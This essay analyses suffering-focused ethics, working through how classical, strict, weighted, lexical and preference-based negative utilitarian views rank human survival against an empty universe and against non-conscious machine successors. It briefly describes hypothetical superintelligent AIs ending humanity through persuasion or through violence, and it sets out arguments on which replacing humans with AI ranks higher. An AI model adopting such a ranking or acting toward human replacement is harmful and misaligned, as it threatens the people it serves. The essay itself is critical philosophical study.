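# Suffering-focused ethics and the replacement of humanity by non-conscious successors

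## What outcomes are being ranked, and in what terms?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Some proponents think only suffering matters morally. Others also care about happiness, fairness or freedom, but give suffering more weight. On several of these views, a civilization of machines without experiences may rank above the continued existence of humanity, because humans suffer and such machines do not. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), ideas that favour letting AI systems succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum in recent years.

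Whether the ranking really follows depends on which moral view someone holds, and on what exactly they are comparing.

### The moral views

Classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, ranks outcomes by their total happiness minus their total suffering, giving the two equal weight. It makes no difference whose happiness it is or when it occurs. An extra happy person makes the world better, and enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering.

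A negative utilitarian also compares outcomes by how people and animals fare in them, but gives priority to suffering. In the simplest version, only suffering counts, and less of it is always better. Other versions give happiness some role, for instance by using it to break ties or by giving it less weight than suffering.

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring new sentient beings into existence. Sentient beings are those that can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. The best-known antinatalist today is the philosopher David Benatar. Antinatalism does not by itself favour ending lives that have already begun.

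Negative utilitarianism began as a remark about public policy. In the notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a book against totalitarianism, Karl Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted reformers to tackle ills that everyone can recognise, such as poverty, unemployment and disease, rather than pursue grand schemes for human happiness. He also set the principle beside two others, tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, so he did not expect it to settle every question by itself.

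The name "negative utilitarianism" seems to come from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply to Popper, although the encyclopedia credits Popper with the name as well. Smart objects that the principle would oblige a ruler to destroy the human race painlessly if he could. He applied a maxim that Popper had written for governments to the fate of the whole species.

### The four outcomes

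Four possible futures are enough to bring out where these views differ.

| Outcome | What exists in it | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | People, living with roughly the present mix of happiness and suffering | Yes | Yes |
| Empty universe | No conscious being and no civilization | No | No |
| Non-conscious successor | A civilization of machines that act, build and plan but have no experiences | No | No |
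| Suffering-free sentient future | Conscious beings, none of whom suffers | No | Yes, presumably |

In the baseline outcome, humanity survives in a world that is neither a utopia nor a nightmare. A future with far more or far less misery than the present would have to be ranked separately.

Suffering could conceivably end without sentient life ending, so the comparison should include a sentient future without suffering. Its inhabitants might be distant descendants of today's people whose biology no longer produces pain or despair, or conscious machines that don't suffer. Nobody knows whether such a future is attainable, but its place in the ranking matters because someone who prefers non-conscious successors to human survival might still prefer this future to both.

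By stipulation, the empty universe and the non-conscious successor outcome also contain no animals. If wild animals lived among the unfeeling factories, there would still be hunger, disease and fear. Without animals, nobody feels anything in either outcome, and the two differ only in whether machines are operating.

The phrase "human extinction" doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. In an article for Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile P. Torres separates terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. An empty universe would be a final extinction. Replacement by unfeeling machines would be a terminal extinction, and also a final one unless those machines count as successors.

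Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the literature defines "humanity" in conflicting ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and on that definition humanity would survive being replaced by machines with no inner life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count only those descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to that of present people, which would exclude the machines if moral status requires experience. According to *‘Humanity’*, whether people ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what they take humanity to be, which in turn depends on what they value about humans. People who agree that human extinction would be terrible can therefore have different futures in mind.

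### Machines that feel nothing

The members of a non-conscious successor experience nothing, however clever they become. They design power stations, prove theorems and plan centuries ahead, but they have no more experience than a robot vacuum cleaner is usually thought to have. The robot maps a room, steers around chair legs and drives back to its dock when its battery runs low, much as if it wanted to get there. Hardly anyone thinks that it feels hungry beforehand or relieved when it docks.

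Consciousness here means having any experience at all. Sentience is narrower. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) defines a sentient being as one with valenced consciousness, meaning experiences that are positive or negative for the being itself. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but never minded anything would be conscious but not sentient, and it could not suffer. The ranking therefore doesn't strictly require successors to lack consciousness, but successors that lack it cannot suffer, because they have no experiences.

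Behaviour alone does not show which machines feel something. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) uses the term "functional valenced states" for states that play the role of pleasure or pain in a system, whether or not the system consciously experiences them. For example, a machine might have an internal signal that makes it drop its task, back away from a fire, remember the place and warn other machines. This signal does much of what pain does in an animal, and the machine might even report that it was in agony. A non-conscious successor could have many such signals and make many such reports without suffering, because by assumption nobody feels them.

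In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) considers a more extreme case, an astronomically large lookup table that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. The table could act intelligently just by matching each input to an entry and reading out the result. Most theories of consciousness tie it to something in a system's internal workings, and the table has almost none. Only a theory that infers consciousness from behaviour alone could apply to it, and Hoel thinks such theories face perhaps insurmountable problems. Nobody will build a civilization out of lookup tables, but the case is useful because it combines intelligent behaviour with as little inner complexity as possible.

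Some philosophers reject sentientism, the view that a being matters morally for its own sake if and only if it is sentient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys several authors who think that an AI system might have moral standing without consciousness, for example because it has sufficiently complex preferences and goals. The paper's own argument concerns systems that are stipulated to have no experience of any kind. If these authors are right, the successor civilization might contain beings who could be wronged and whose aims could fail, but it would still contain no felt suffering. A person who cares only about felt suffering can set aside the further question of whether a thwarted aim is bad when nobody feels the frustration.

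Researchers have not settled which machines, if any, are conscious. One approach combines the implications of many theories into a single probability, but Hoel reports that the result can range from 1 to 80 percent depending on the assumptions. We can still assume, for the sake of argument, that the machines feel nothing, and ask how good or bad their civilization would be.

### A society with nobody in it

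The replacement of humanity by non-conscious successors is usually considered a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society more intricate and technologically capable than anything on Earth today, but without any being who is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance. He calls it "a Disneyland without children" because nobody would be there to benefit from its economic miracles.

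*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind differing opinions on AI risk, finds the same thought in three chains of argument from two speakers. They reason that value and meaning may depend on consciousness, so a world without consciousness would have no value, and eliminating every conscious mind would be a moral disaster. Hoel starts from the similar premise that consciousness is central to moral value. On this view, machines that provably lacked consciousness could protect what ultimately matters but never possess it, and they would have no claim to take humanity's place.

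Bostrom objects that such a society would have nobody to benefit from it, but it would also have nobody to suffer. Someone with a suffering-focused view may therefore judge the same society differently. If missing happiness is no loss, or only a small one compared with the suffering that disappears along with it, then the absence of famine, torture and bereavement matters far more than the absence of beneficiaries.

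Hoel lists preventing AI suffering, which he thinks might otherwise become vast, among the benefits of building machines that cannot feel. He applies the point only to machines and means it to protect humanity's position. On a strict suffering-focused view, the same point extends to people. If it counts in favor of a machine civilization that none of its members can suffer, it is hard to see why this should stop counting when the alternative is a human civilization whose members can.

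A negative utilitarian can accept everything in Bostrom's description of the uninhabited society, including the claim that nothing good happens there. If value depends only on experience, that society's value is zero for classical and negative utilitarians alike. They disagree about whether the present world is better or worse than that. A classical utilitarian who thinks that happiness outweighs suffering in human life will rank the present world higher, while someone who counts only suffering will rank it lower, because any suffering at all gives it a negative value.

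### Better outcomes and duties to bring them about

Someone can judge one outcome better than another without holding that anyone should bring it about. Torres separates evaluative claims, which concern what is good, bad or better, from deontic claims, which concern what is right, wrong or obligatory. In a familiar example from moral philosophy, a surgeon could save five patients who will die without new organs by killing one healthy visitor. Many people think it is better, other things being equal, for five people to live than for one, but also think the surgeon must not kill the visitor.

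A ranking of outcomes creates a duty only when combined with a further principle, such as the act utilitarian view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. If a negative utilitarian accepts this principle and ranks the non-conscious successor above human survival, they must conclude that anyone with the means to bring about the replacement should do so. Someone who believes in rights, or in limits on what one person may do to another, can accept the ranking but deny that anyone has this duty.

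An outcome can be better than the alternatives without being good. Torres cites the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who holds that an empty world is the best possible world but declines to call it good. This is consistent, because the best possible world may be only the least bad one.

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) draws a second distinction, between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. People can evaluate the two separately, just as a person can dread the pain of dying but be untroubled by the thought of no longer existing, or dread both.

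Two of the scenarios Torres describes lead to the same state, the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, through very different processes. In one, a highly persuasive superintelligent AI convinces everybody that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. In the other, the AI attacks with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens and brings down the systems people depend on. Almost everyone regards the violent process as terrible, including most of those who would welcome the end state.

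Torres distinguishes three positions on the end state itself. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, so a painless and voluntary end would not be bad at all. On further-loss views, Being Extinct adds a loss of its own. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and the death of 99 percent of humanity is much smaller than the difference between the death of 99 percent and the death of everyone, because only the last eliminates humanity's whole future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that future at 500 trillion people, if the species lasts another 10 million years with a stable population and lifetimes of a century. Sidgwick thought that even a universal and voluntary refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

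Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Anyone who ranks an empty universe or a non-conscious successor above human survival is a pro-extinctionist in this sense, at least if extinction means the end of *Homo sapiens*. The ranking concerns only the outcomes, so a pro-extinctionist can still condemn nearly every way of bringing them about. A negative utilitarian also counts the terror and pain caused on the way to a world without suffering, because they are suffering like any other.

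## How does negative utilitarianism rank the outcomes?

The versions of negative utilitarianism can rank the four outcomes differently. This is easiest to see by applying each version to the same simple numerical example.

Suppose that human survival contains 900 units of happiness and 600 units of suffering, 50 of them extreme, like the suffering of someone being tortured. The empty universe and the non-conscious successor contain neither happiness nor suffering. The suffering-free sentient future contains 900 units of happiness and no suffering. These figures are arbitrary because nobody has measured the real quantities, except that human survival is given more happiness than suffering on purpose. If a view still ranks survival below an empty universe, the reason must be how it weighs suffering, not an assumption that human life contains more suffering than happiness.

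The figures cover the end states only. They leave out whatever people would suffer while humanity died out or machines took over.

In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, Fricke (2002) counts every mental state we would prefer not to experience as suffering, and every mental state towards which we are at least neutral as happiness.

### The main versions and their scores

In the formulas below, H is the total happiness in an outcome and S is the total suffering, both written as positive numbers.

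**Classical utilitarianism** gives an outcome the value H − S. Human survival scores 900 − 600 = +300. The suffering-free sentient future scores +900, and the other two outcomes score zero.

**Strict negative utilitarianism** drops H and values each outcome at −S, so human survival scores −600 and the other three outcomes tie at zero. The 900 units of happiness do not affect the ranking, and no larger amount would. Knutsson (2017) states this version as the rule that an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to less total suffering. Someone choosing among the three outcomes without suffering would act rightly whichever they chose.

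The philosopher Toby Ord, who rejects negative utilitarianism, classifies its versions by how much more weight they give to suffering than to happiness. He calls the strict version "absolute" and the weighted version "weak". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* disputes much of his essay, but it reproduces his definitions and lists authors who have defended views close to each.

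**Weighted negative utilitarianism** gives an outcome the value H − wS, where H is happiness, S is suffering, and w is a weight greater than 1. With a weight of 1.2, human survival scores 900 − 720 = +180, which is better than the score of 0 for an empty universe. With a weight of 2, it scores 900 − 1,200 = −300. The score crosses zero at a weight of 1.5 because the example contains 1.5 times as much happiness as suffering. If human life contained 1,200 units of happiness and the same suffering, the crossing point would be 2. Two people who use the same weight can therefore disagree about whether an empty universe would be better because they disagree about how happy people are.

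Ord also allows the exchange rate to vary with the amount of suffering. For example, someone might weigh ordinary suffering equally with happiness but count each unit of extreme suffering ten times. Human survival then scores 900 − 550 − 500 = −150. The score is negative if a unit of extreme suffering counts more than seven times as much as a unit of happiness, even though extreme suffering is only a twelfth of all the suffering in the example.

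Such a weight is hard to interpret. Fricke argues that we can only put happiness and suffering on a common scale by looking at which combinations people would accept. Suppose someone runs for ten minutes through cold and rain to see a film. If the film only just makes the run worthwhile, then its happiness equals the run's suffering, because that is how we defined the units. A weight of 2 would imply that the runner is mistaken, and that the film would have to be twice as enjoyable to make up for the run. Fricke finds this a very strange kind of mistake. A defender of the weighted version could reply that the weight might express how much more urgent it is to relieve a person's suffering than to provide an equal amount of missing happiness, without implying that the runner misjudged her own evening. But the weight would then need a separate moral defence, which people's preferences about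 their own lives can't provide.

**Lexical negative utilitarianism** compares suffering (S) first and considers happiness (H) only when two outcomes contain equal suffering, so it doesn't give each outcome a single score. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The view ranks all three outcomes without suffering above human survival. Among those three, the suffering-free sentient future comes first because it has 900 units of happiness and the other two have none.

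Principles other than promoting happiness could also break the tie. Clark Wolf, whose work Knutsson (2024) regards as perhaps the most accurate in population ethics, ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and allows other principles to decide between outcomes with equal misery. Fricke describes a further variant, in which reducing suffering is a duty and promoting happiness is praiseworthy but optional. On that view, a person who chose the suffering-free sentient future over an empty universe would deserve praise, but a person who chose the empty universe would not deserve blame.

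**The lexical threshold view** gives this kind of priority to extreme suffering only. One way to apply it is to compare the amounts of extreme suffering first and use H − S to break ties. Human survival contains 50 units of extreme suffering and the other outcomes contain none, so it ranks last however much happiness it contains. Without those 50 units, it would contain 900 units of happiness and 550 of ordinary suffering, and would score +350, well above the empty universe.

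The results are as follows. Where a version has no single score, the table gives the place in the ranking instead.

| Version | Human survival | Empty universe | Non-conscious successor | Suffering-free sentient future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: H − S | +300 | 0 | 0 | +900 |
| Strict: −S | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted, w = 1.2 | +180 | 0 | 0 | +900 |
| Weighted, w = 2 | −300 | 0 | 0 | +900 |
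| Lexical: less S, then more H | Last | Tied second | Tied second | First |
| Lexical threshold, 50 extreme units present | Last | Tied second | Tied second | First |
| Lexical threshold, extreme units removed | +350 | 0 | 0 | +900 |

The suffering-free sentient future ranks first or ties for first in every row, and the empty universe always ties with the non-conscious successor. Whether human survival ranks below those two depends on the version of negative utilitarianism, the weight given to suffering and the amount of extreme suffering. Someone who ranks the non-conscious successor above human survival on the weighted or lexical version should still prefer a future in which conscious beings live without suffering. A strict negative utilitarian has no preference between that future and the non-conscious successor.

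A classical utilitarian can reach a similar ranking from different figures. If human survival contained 600 units of happiness and 900 of suffering, it would score −300 on the classical formula. Ord uses the name "strong practically-negative utilitarianism" for classical utilitarianism combined with the belief that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that this definition is too narrow, because utilitarians count all sentient beings, most of whom are not human. The example above counts only people, and adding the animals that live alongside them would change the figures for human survival, perhaps by a lot.

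### When it matters who suffers

The example so far has used totals. Some versions of negative utilitarianism also depend on how happiness and suffering are spread across people, so they can rank one world above another even when both have the same totals.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines the lexical threshold view in terms of whole lives. He assumes that we can order lives by how well they go overall, with a zero point below which a life is not worth living. On his definition, there is some terrible level of lifetime welfare such that adding even one life at that level makes a population worse, no matter how many good lives are added along with it. In symbols,

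X ≻ X + Y + [L<sub>tortured</sub>]

where X is any population, Y is any group of people whose lives are worth living, [L<sub>tortured</sub>] is one person at the terrible level, and ≻ means "is morally better than". If X is an empty population, the formula implies that it is better for nobody to exist than for the people in Y to exist together with one tortured person.

Two ways of filling in the example show what difference this makes.

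- **Suffering spread evenly.** Fifty people each have 18 units of happiness and 12 of suffering, and one of the 12 is extreme. Every life has a balance of +6.
- **Suffering concentrated.** Fifty people each have 18 units of happiness and 11 of suffering, none of it extreme. A fifty-first person has no happiness and 50 units of extreme suffering.

Both worlds contain 900 units of happiness and 600 units of suffering, including 50 units of extreme suffering. In the first world, everyone has a life worth living, so Mogensen's definition gives no reason to rank it below an empty universe. In the second, one person's life has a balance of −50. If that balance is at or below the terrible level, the second world is worse than an empty universe, and making the other fifty people happier would not change this.

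A view whose threshold depends on how severe a single experience is would rank both worlds below the empty universe, because both contain extreme suffering. Someone who accepts a lexical threshold therefore has to decide whether good times in a person's life can make up for a terrible hour in the same life.

Proponents of the lexical threshold view also have to decide how low the threshold lies. Mogensen points out that it could be so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever live a life below it. In that case the view might not favour an empty universe, though he grants that versions with so low a threshold may be only theoretical curiosities.

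Fricke considers another version, which he calls negative utilitarianism with compensation. It allows a person's happiness to make up for that person's own suffering, but never for anybody else's. To apply it, we work out each person's balance of happiness and suffering, ignore everyone whose balance is zero or better, and add up the negative balances. He illustrates it with two people in three possible worlds.

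| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: happiness / suffering | 2 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 6 |
| Second person: happiness / suffering | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Classical score | −1 | 0 | **+1** |
| Strict negative score | **−6** | −7 | −7 |
| Score with compensation | −3 | **−2** | −4 |

A classical utilitarian prefers World 3, because the second person's happiness makes the total highest. A strict negative utilitarian prefers World 1, which has the least suffering. World 2 is best according to Compensation, because the first person has one more unit of suffering than in World 1 but also two more units of happiness, and so is better off on balance.

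The same method ranks the two versions of human survival differently. When suffering is spread evenly, every life has a positive balance, so there is no uncompensated suffering. Fricke thinks the view would then have to require maximising happiness, since otherwise it would permit any amount of cruelty to happy people as long as their lives stayed just above zero. With that addition, human survival ranks above the empty universe. When suffering is concentrated, human survival scores −50 and comes last.

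The compensated version of negative utilitarianism is more lenient than the strict version about the ups and downs of ordinary lives. But it would still rank a world with billions of happy people and one wretched life below an empty universe, at least if nothing could be done to improve that life. It would also favour an empty universe over the real world, where some people's lives contain far more misery than happiness.

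### Counting frustrated preferences

Some utilitarians measure how well things go by whether people get what they want, rather than by how they feel. Negative preference utilitarianism, the negative form of this view, aims to minimise frustrated preferences. Fricke suggests multiplying the number of frustrated preferences by their average intensity. If people have 1,000 preferences and 300 are frustrated, with an average intensity of 2 among those 300, the score is −600, and the 700 satisfied preferences add nothing to it.

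Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that satisfied preferences add no value. Other things being equal, he holds, it is equally good for a preference to exist and be satisfied as for it never to exist. He calls this antifrustrationism. On this view, someone who develops a craving for oysters and then eats some is no better off than if she had never wanted oysters.

Fehige compares a life to a barrel of water, in a passage that Knutsson quotes. The barrel is full if every preference is satisfied, and nothing can make it fuller. Each frustrated preference removes a glass of water, so one small frustration in a satisfied life makes only a small difference but still leaves the barrel slightly less than full. Fehige concludes that "nothing can be better than an empty world", meaning a world without preferences.

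Antifrustrationism differs from strict negative utilitarianism in how it treats people who already exist. On this view, someone who would rather have both the cold run and the film than neither is better off with both, so happiness can make up for suffering. Fricke adds that one person's happiness can also make up for another's suffering if the preferences on one side are strong enough. Most people also have a very strong preference to go on living, which killing them would frustrate. Antifrustrationism is much less favourable to adding new people, because their satisfied preferences would not make the world better, while their frustrated ones would make it worse.

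Two of the four outcomes rank differently when we count preferences. The suffering-free sentient future may no longer tie for first place, because a person can have a frustrated preference without suffering from it. Suppose a woman in that future wants her friend's novel to find readers, and dies contentedly without learning that nobody ever opened it. If preferences like hers count, this future scores slightly below zero, so an empty world is better.

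The empty universe also becomes harder to score if it came about because humanity died out. Many of the people who once lived in it presumably wanted their families, their work or humanity itself to continue, and extinction would frustrate those preferences. Preference utilitarians disagree about whether the preferences of the dead still count. If they do, the universe that humanity leaves behind is not an empty world in Fehige's sense, although nobody is in it. To compare it with human survival, we would have to weigh those preferences against all the frustrations of the people who would otherwise have lived.

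Fricke proposes a version that avoids much of this by minimising only those frustrated preferences that the person acting could have satisfied by choosing differently. Any child will certainly have some preferences that nobody can satisfy, but on this version they do not count against having her, so parents are usually free to have the child or not. By the same reasoning, the unavoidable frustrations of future generations do not count against letting humanity continue. However, the theory no longer gives a ranking of outcomes that holds for everyone, because which frustrations a person should avoid depends on what that person is able to do.

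### Is a non-conscious successor any different from an empty universe?

If only experiences matter, replacement by non-conscious machines ranks equal to an empty universe. Knutsson notes that on both classical and strict negative utilitarianism, only well-being has final value, meaning value for its own sake. A machine civilization that fills the galaxy for a billion years therefore has the same value as empty space. This ranking depends on certainty that the machines feel nothing, since even a small chance that they suffer would count against them.

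Negative utilitarianism ranks a universe of non-conscious machines equal to an empty one, because neither contains suffering. The fact that the machines would not suffer is therefore no reason to build them. Someone who wants them to succeed humanity needs another reason, and it can't be that anybody would enjoy the result.

Preference-based views may break the tie. Unfeeling machines could still have goals, and some of those goals would go unmet, as when a space probe misses its target. If unmet goals count as frustrated preferences, the machine civilization has negative value, while an empty universe with no history of preferences has a value of zero.

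Whether unfeeling machines count depends on what a preference is. In the foreword to the book that contains Fehige's paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) write that morality is essentially about welfare and that welfare is "all about preferences". This leaves open whether something that feels nothing can have preferences in the relevant sense. Fricke mentions that a preference can be either a wish that a being actually feels or how the being would respond if it were fully informed. Unfeeling machines have no felt wishes, but a sufficiently sophisticated machine might well respond to new information by choosing one thing over another. Fricke was not writing about machines, so his remark does not settle whether they have preferences. It does show that a preference utilitarian who wants to exclude them has to add that a preference must involve consciousness.

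If machine goals do count, and 200 of them fail with an average intensity of 1, the non-conscious successor scores −200. It ranks below the empty universe but above human survival, which scored −600 in the example with 1,000 preferences. If the machines are more ambitious and 5,000 goals fail, the successor scores −5,000 and human survival is much better. The ranking now depends heavily on the civilization's size, because a larger one is likely to have more failed goals. It's also unclear how to measure the intensity of a goal that nobody feels. One possible measure is the amount of resources a machine would give up for it, but a thermostat connected to a power station can use enormous resources without caring about the temperature.

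The machines could avoid the penalty for frustrated preferences if they achieved all their goals, perhaps because their designers gave them only modest ones. Under antifrustrationism, a universe of such machines would then rank equal to the empty universe again. It could never rank higher, because a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all.

The machines could rank higher if something besides experience and preferences has value. Knutsson describes a theory on which beauty has final value alongside well-being. Combining this idea with the strict negative formula might give an outcome the value B − S, where B is the amount of beauty it contains. If the machines build beautiful cities, the non-conscious successor scores above zero. An empty universe might also contain some beauty, such as the rings of a planet, so the machines rank above it only if they add more beauty than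 they destroy. If they dismantled the planet to build warehouses, they could easily rank below it.

A lexical negative utilitarian who follows Wolf's approach could use beauty only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. A universe with the machines and even a few beautiful buildings would then rank above an otherwise identical empty universe.

Knowledge, like beauty, could break the tie. The machines might prove theorems that no human would ever have found, and someone who values knowledge for its own sake may regard this as an achievement. But many people who value beauty and knowledge may really value the experience of seeing and understanding. If so, a painting that nobody sees or a proof that nobody understands would add no value, and the tie would remain because the machines do not consciously see or understand anything.

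Adding beauty or knowledge to the theory also changes how it scores human survival, because a surviving humanity would have paintings and proofs too, as well as people who enjoy them. On the formula B − S, survival scores above zero only if the beauty in it is worth more than 600 units. Someone who thinks it is could reject replacement without giving happiness any weight.

### How the best outcome can fail to be good

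Knutsson ranks an empty world as the best possible but refuses to call it good. This fits his view that there is no positive welfare. He holds that suffering makes a life go worse, but nothing raises a life above the level of having no problems at all. If this is right, the highest possible value is zero. An empty world has that value because nothing bad happens to anyone in it, but it isn't good, because zero means only that there is nothing bad.

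In negative utilitarianism, suffering works like penalty points on a driving licence. Drivers get points for offences, and careful driving never takes them below zero. A licence with no points is the best anyone can have, but it brings no reward. A driver who goes from six points to none has a better licence because something bad has gone, and a universe that goes from 600 units of suffering to none is better in the same sense.

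Knutsson explains ordinary talk about what is good for people in a similar way. When he says it was good for someone to become healthier, he means that the person would otherwise have been worse off, not that good health has positive value of its own. Similarly, he might call a visit to a spa pleasant, but he would be comparing it with his usual experiences, which contain more discomfort.

If Knutsson is right that there is no positive welfare, the 900 units of happiness in human survival become zero. The classical formula then gives 0 − 600 = −600, the same as the strict negative score. So only someone who thinks happiness is real and good must add a rule that ignores happiness to get the same ranking.

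Knutsson's claim that an empty population is best concerns the value of the population itself and not its effects, so it leaves open what would happen if people tried to bring such a world about. He also allows that some populations larger than zero might be equally good, such as a group of people who live without any problems. The philosopher Robert Huseby, whom Knutsson cites, similarly defends a view on which an empty world is among the best conceivable worlds in terms of welfare. "Best" here means only that nothing is better, so the claim gives no reason to prefer an empty universe to a future in which conscious beings live without any suffering.

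The weighted and lexical versions give happiness some positive value, so they count the suffering-free sentient future as good and rank it above the empty universe. A weighted negative utilitarian who ranks the non-conscious machines above human survival can therefore regard them as a poor second best.

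## Why think happiness cannot make up for suffering?

In the numerical example, human survival contained more happiness than suffering, yet it still ranked below a civilization of unfeeling machines on several views. Defenders of those views have to explain why the greater happiness doesn't make survival better. Some argue that happiness is valuable only for the suffering it prevents or relieves. Others grant that happiness is good but deny that it can compensate for suffering, or at least for the worst suffering.

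### One person's pain and another's pleasure

Popper gave two reasons for putting suffering first. He wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone who is already doing well happier. He also rejected treating pain as a negative amount of pleasure on a single scale. In his view, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" morally, least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that he returned to this in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), where he wrote that we should never try to balance anybody's misery against somebody else's happiness.

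The claim about other people is probably the easiest to accept. A patient who sits through a painful hour at the dentist's so that she can enjoy her food again gets the benefit herself. If a stranger had to sit through that hour for her, it would hurt just as much and he would get nothing for it.

But the stranger would also get nothing if his painful hour spared somebody else a worse one. If the separateness of people rules out causing one person pain to give another pleasure, it seems to rule out this trade too, yet a negative utilitarian has to approve of it. The Center replies that most people accept causing some suffering to prevent more, but not to create pleasure. That may well be true, but it is another intuition, which the separateness of people doesn't explain.

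In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Ord suspects that Popper's example appeals to readers for a different reason. The example compares a man who suffers with a man who is doing well, so readers may want to help the first man simply because he is worse off. Ord's test is a choice between sparing a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person cares at least partly about who is worst off.

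The Center answers that it is hard to imagine giving a miserable person happiness without also imagining that it eases their misery. It proposes a choice between preventing extreme suffering for someone who is otherwise very well off and giving miserable people pleasures that don't relieve their suffering. It expects most people to prevent the extreme suffering, and they probably would. However, Ord's case involves minor suffering, while the Center's involves extreme suffering. Someone who gives the expected answer in both cases thinks that severity matters a great deal, which fits the weighted or the lexical threshold view better than the strict one.

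### Does a contented person lack anything?

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) gives a reason to think that extra happiness has no value in itself. His theory draws on Buddhism and Epicurus and concerns only how good an experience is for the person who has it. According to the theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or the wish to get out of an uncomfortable shoe. Stronger cravings make a moment worse, but more pleasure would not improve a moment without cravings.

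Gloor asks us to imagine lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. The most intense pleasure of our lives is available nearby for two hours, but reaching it would take a minute's walk through the cold, and we would remember nothing afterwards. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good in itself, might say that something is wrong with a person who doesn't want to go. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. Someone might get up because she has made pleasure one of her goals, or because picturing it gives her a craving, but without such a goal or craving she has no problem that the pleasure would solve.

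He finds further support in pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but not being bothered by it. If there is no reason to prevent such pain, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving for it to end.

One objection is that an experience can seem better than another even when neither involves craving. Most people, for example, would rather eat pizza than potatoes. Gloor replies that they make this judgment by comparing the two meals from outside. Someone absorbed in eating potatoes, with no thought of pizza, may feel that nothing is missing. He argues that the high points of a life, such as holding one's newborn child, owe much of their appeal to what they mean in the person's life, and would lose a good deal of it if they were based on fake memories. If achieving what one cares about has value, a theory of experience does not cover that value.

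A hedonist can agree that the potato eater's contentment shows that nothing bothers her, but tranquilists and hedonists disagree about whether an experience can be better than that. Gloor concedes that a hedonist could accept much of his psychology and still hold that being very happy is better than being slightly happy, and that neuroscience can't decide between the two views. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) takes the rival position that a thing is good for someone when she takes pleasure in it. So tranquilism is a coherent way to value experiences, but someone who already values joy for its own sake has little reason to stop doing so.

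Gloor's definition of tranquilism covers only conscious moments, but he thinks it extends naturally to states without consciousness, since nobody in them needs anything to change. If tranquilism is right and extends this way, a dreamless sleep is as good as bliss. By the same reasoning, a planet of unfeeling machines is as good as a planet of contented people, as far as experience goes.

However, Gloor doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory. He admits that it gives counterintuitive results about killing happy people who want to go on living, and he allows their goals to override it. He thinks it is more useful for deciding whether to create new beings, who have no goals yet. A person could therefore accept his view of experience and still oppose replacing people who want humanity to continue.

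### Is there anything above neutral?

Knutsson (2022) defends the bolder claim that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one. Epicurus had already taught that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain has gone. Schopenhauer argued that it would be better if the world did not exist, because no goods can compensate for the mere existence of evil. Bather Woods writes in *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer's Compensation Argument for Pessimism* that interpreters usually trace this argument to Schopenhauer's thesis that every good is merely the negation of an evil.

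Knutsson counts an experience as undisturbed only if it contains none of a long list of unpleasant feelings. He takes 52 of them from an encyclopedia entry on hedonism, running from ache to vexation, and adds dozens more, including impatience, embarrassment and the feeling of being an impostor. He suspects that undisturbed experiences may never occur in real life.

One of his reasons is that experiences seem to feel better the less disturbance they contain, as when someone feels better because she is less bored. When he examines his own experience, he finds nothing positive beyond the absence of disturbance. He adds that we can explain why people seek pleasure by supposing that they want to escape boredom, frustration and unpleasant wants. He also cannot make sense of an experience being better than neutral, though he understands perfectly well how one can have something wrong with it.

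Critics usually respond with a counterexample. Someone who is warm, well fed and not thirsty greatly enjoys a chocolate. She felt fine before, and now she feels better. Knutsson answers that she may not have felt entirely fine. People get used to constant discomfort, or are poor at noticing faint discomfort, such as the pressure of the floor against the soles of their feet. Whenever he pays attention to his own experience, he finds some disturbance. At least one other person with a background in philosophy reports the same, though another says he sometimes finds none while meditating.

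This makes the chocolate example less decisive, because we can't be sure that the eater started from an undisturbed state. But two of Knutsson's main reasons also rest on introspection, so the same doubts apply to them. He cites the view that we should give much more weight to people who say they feel something than to people who say they don't. By that standard, the chocolate eater's report of delight should count for more than someone else's failure to find anything positive in his own experience.

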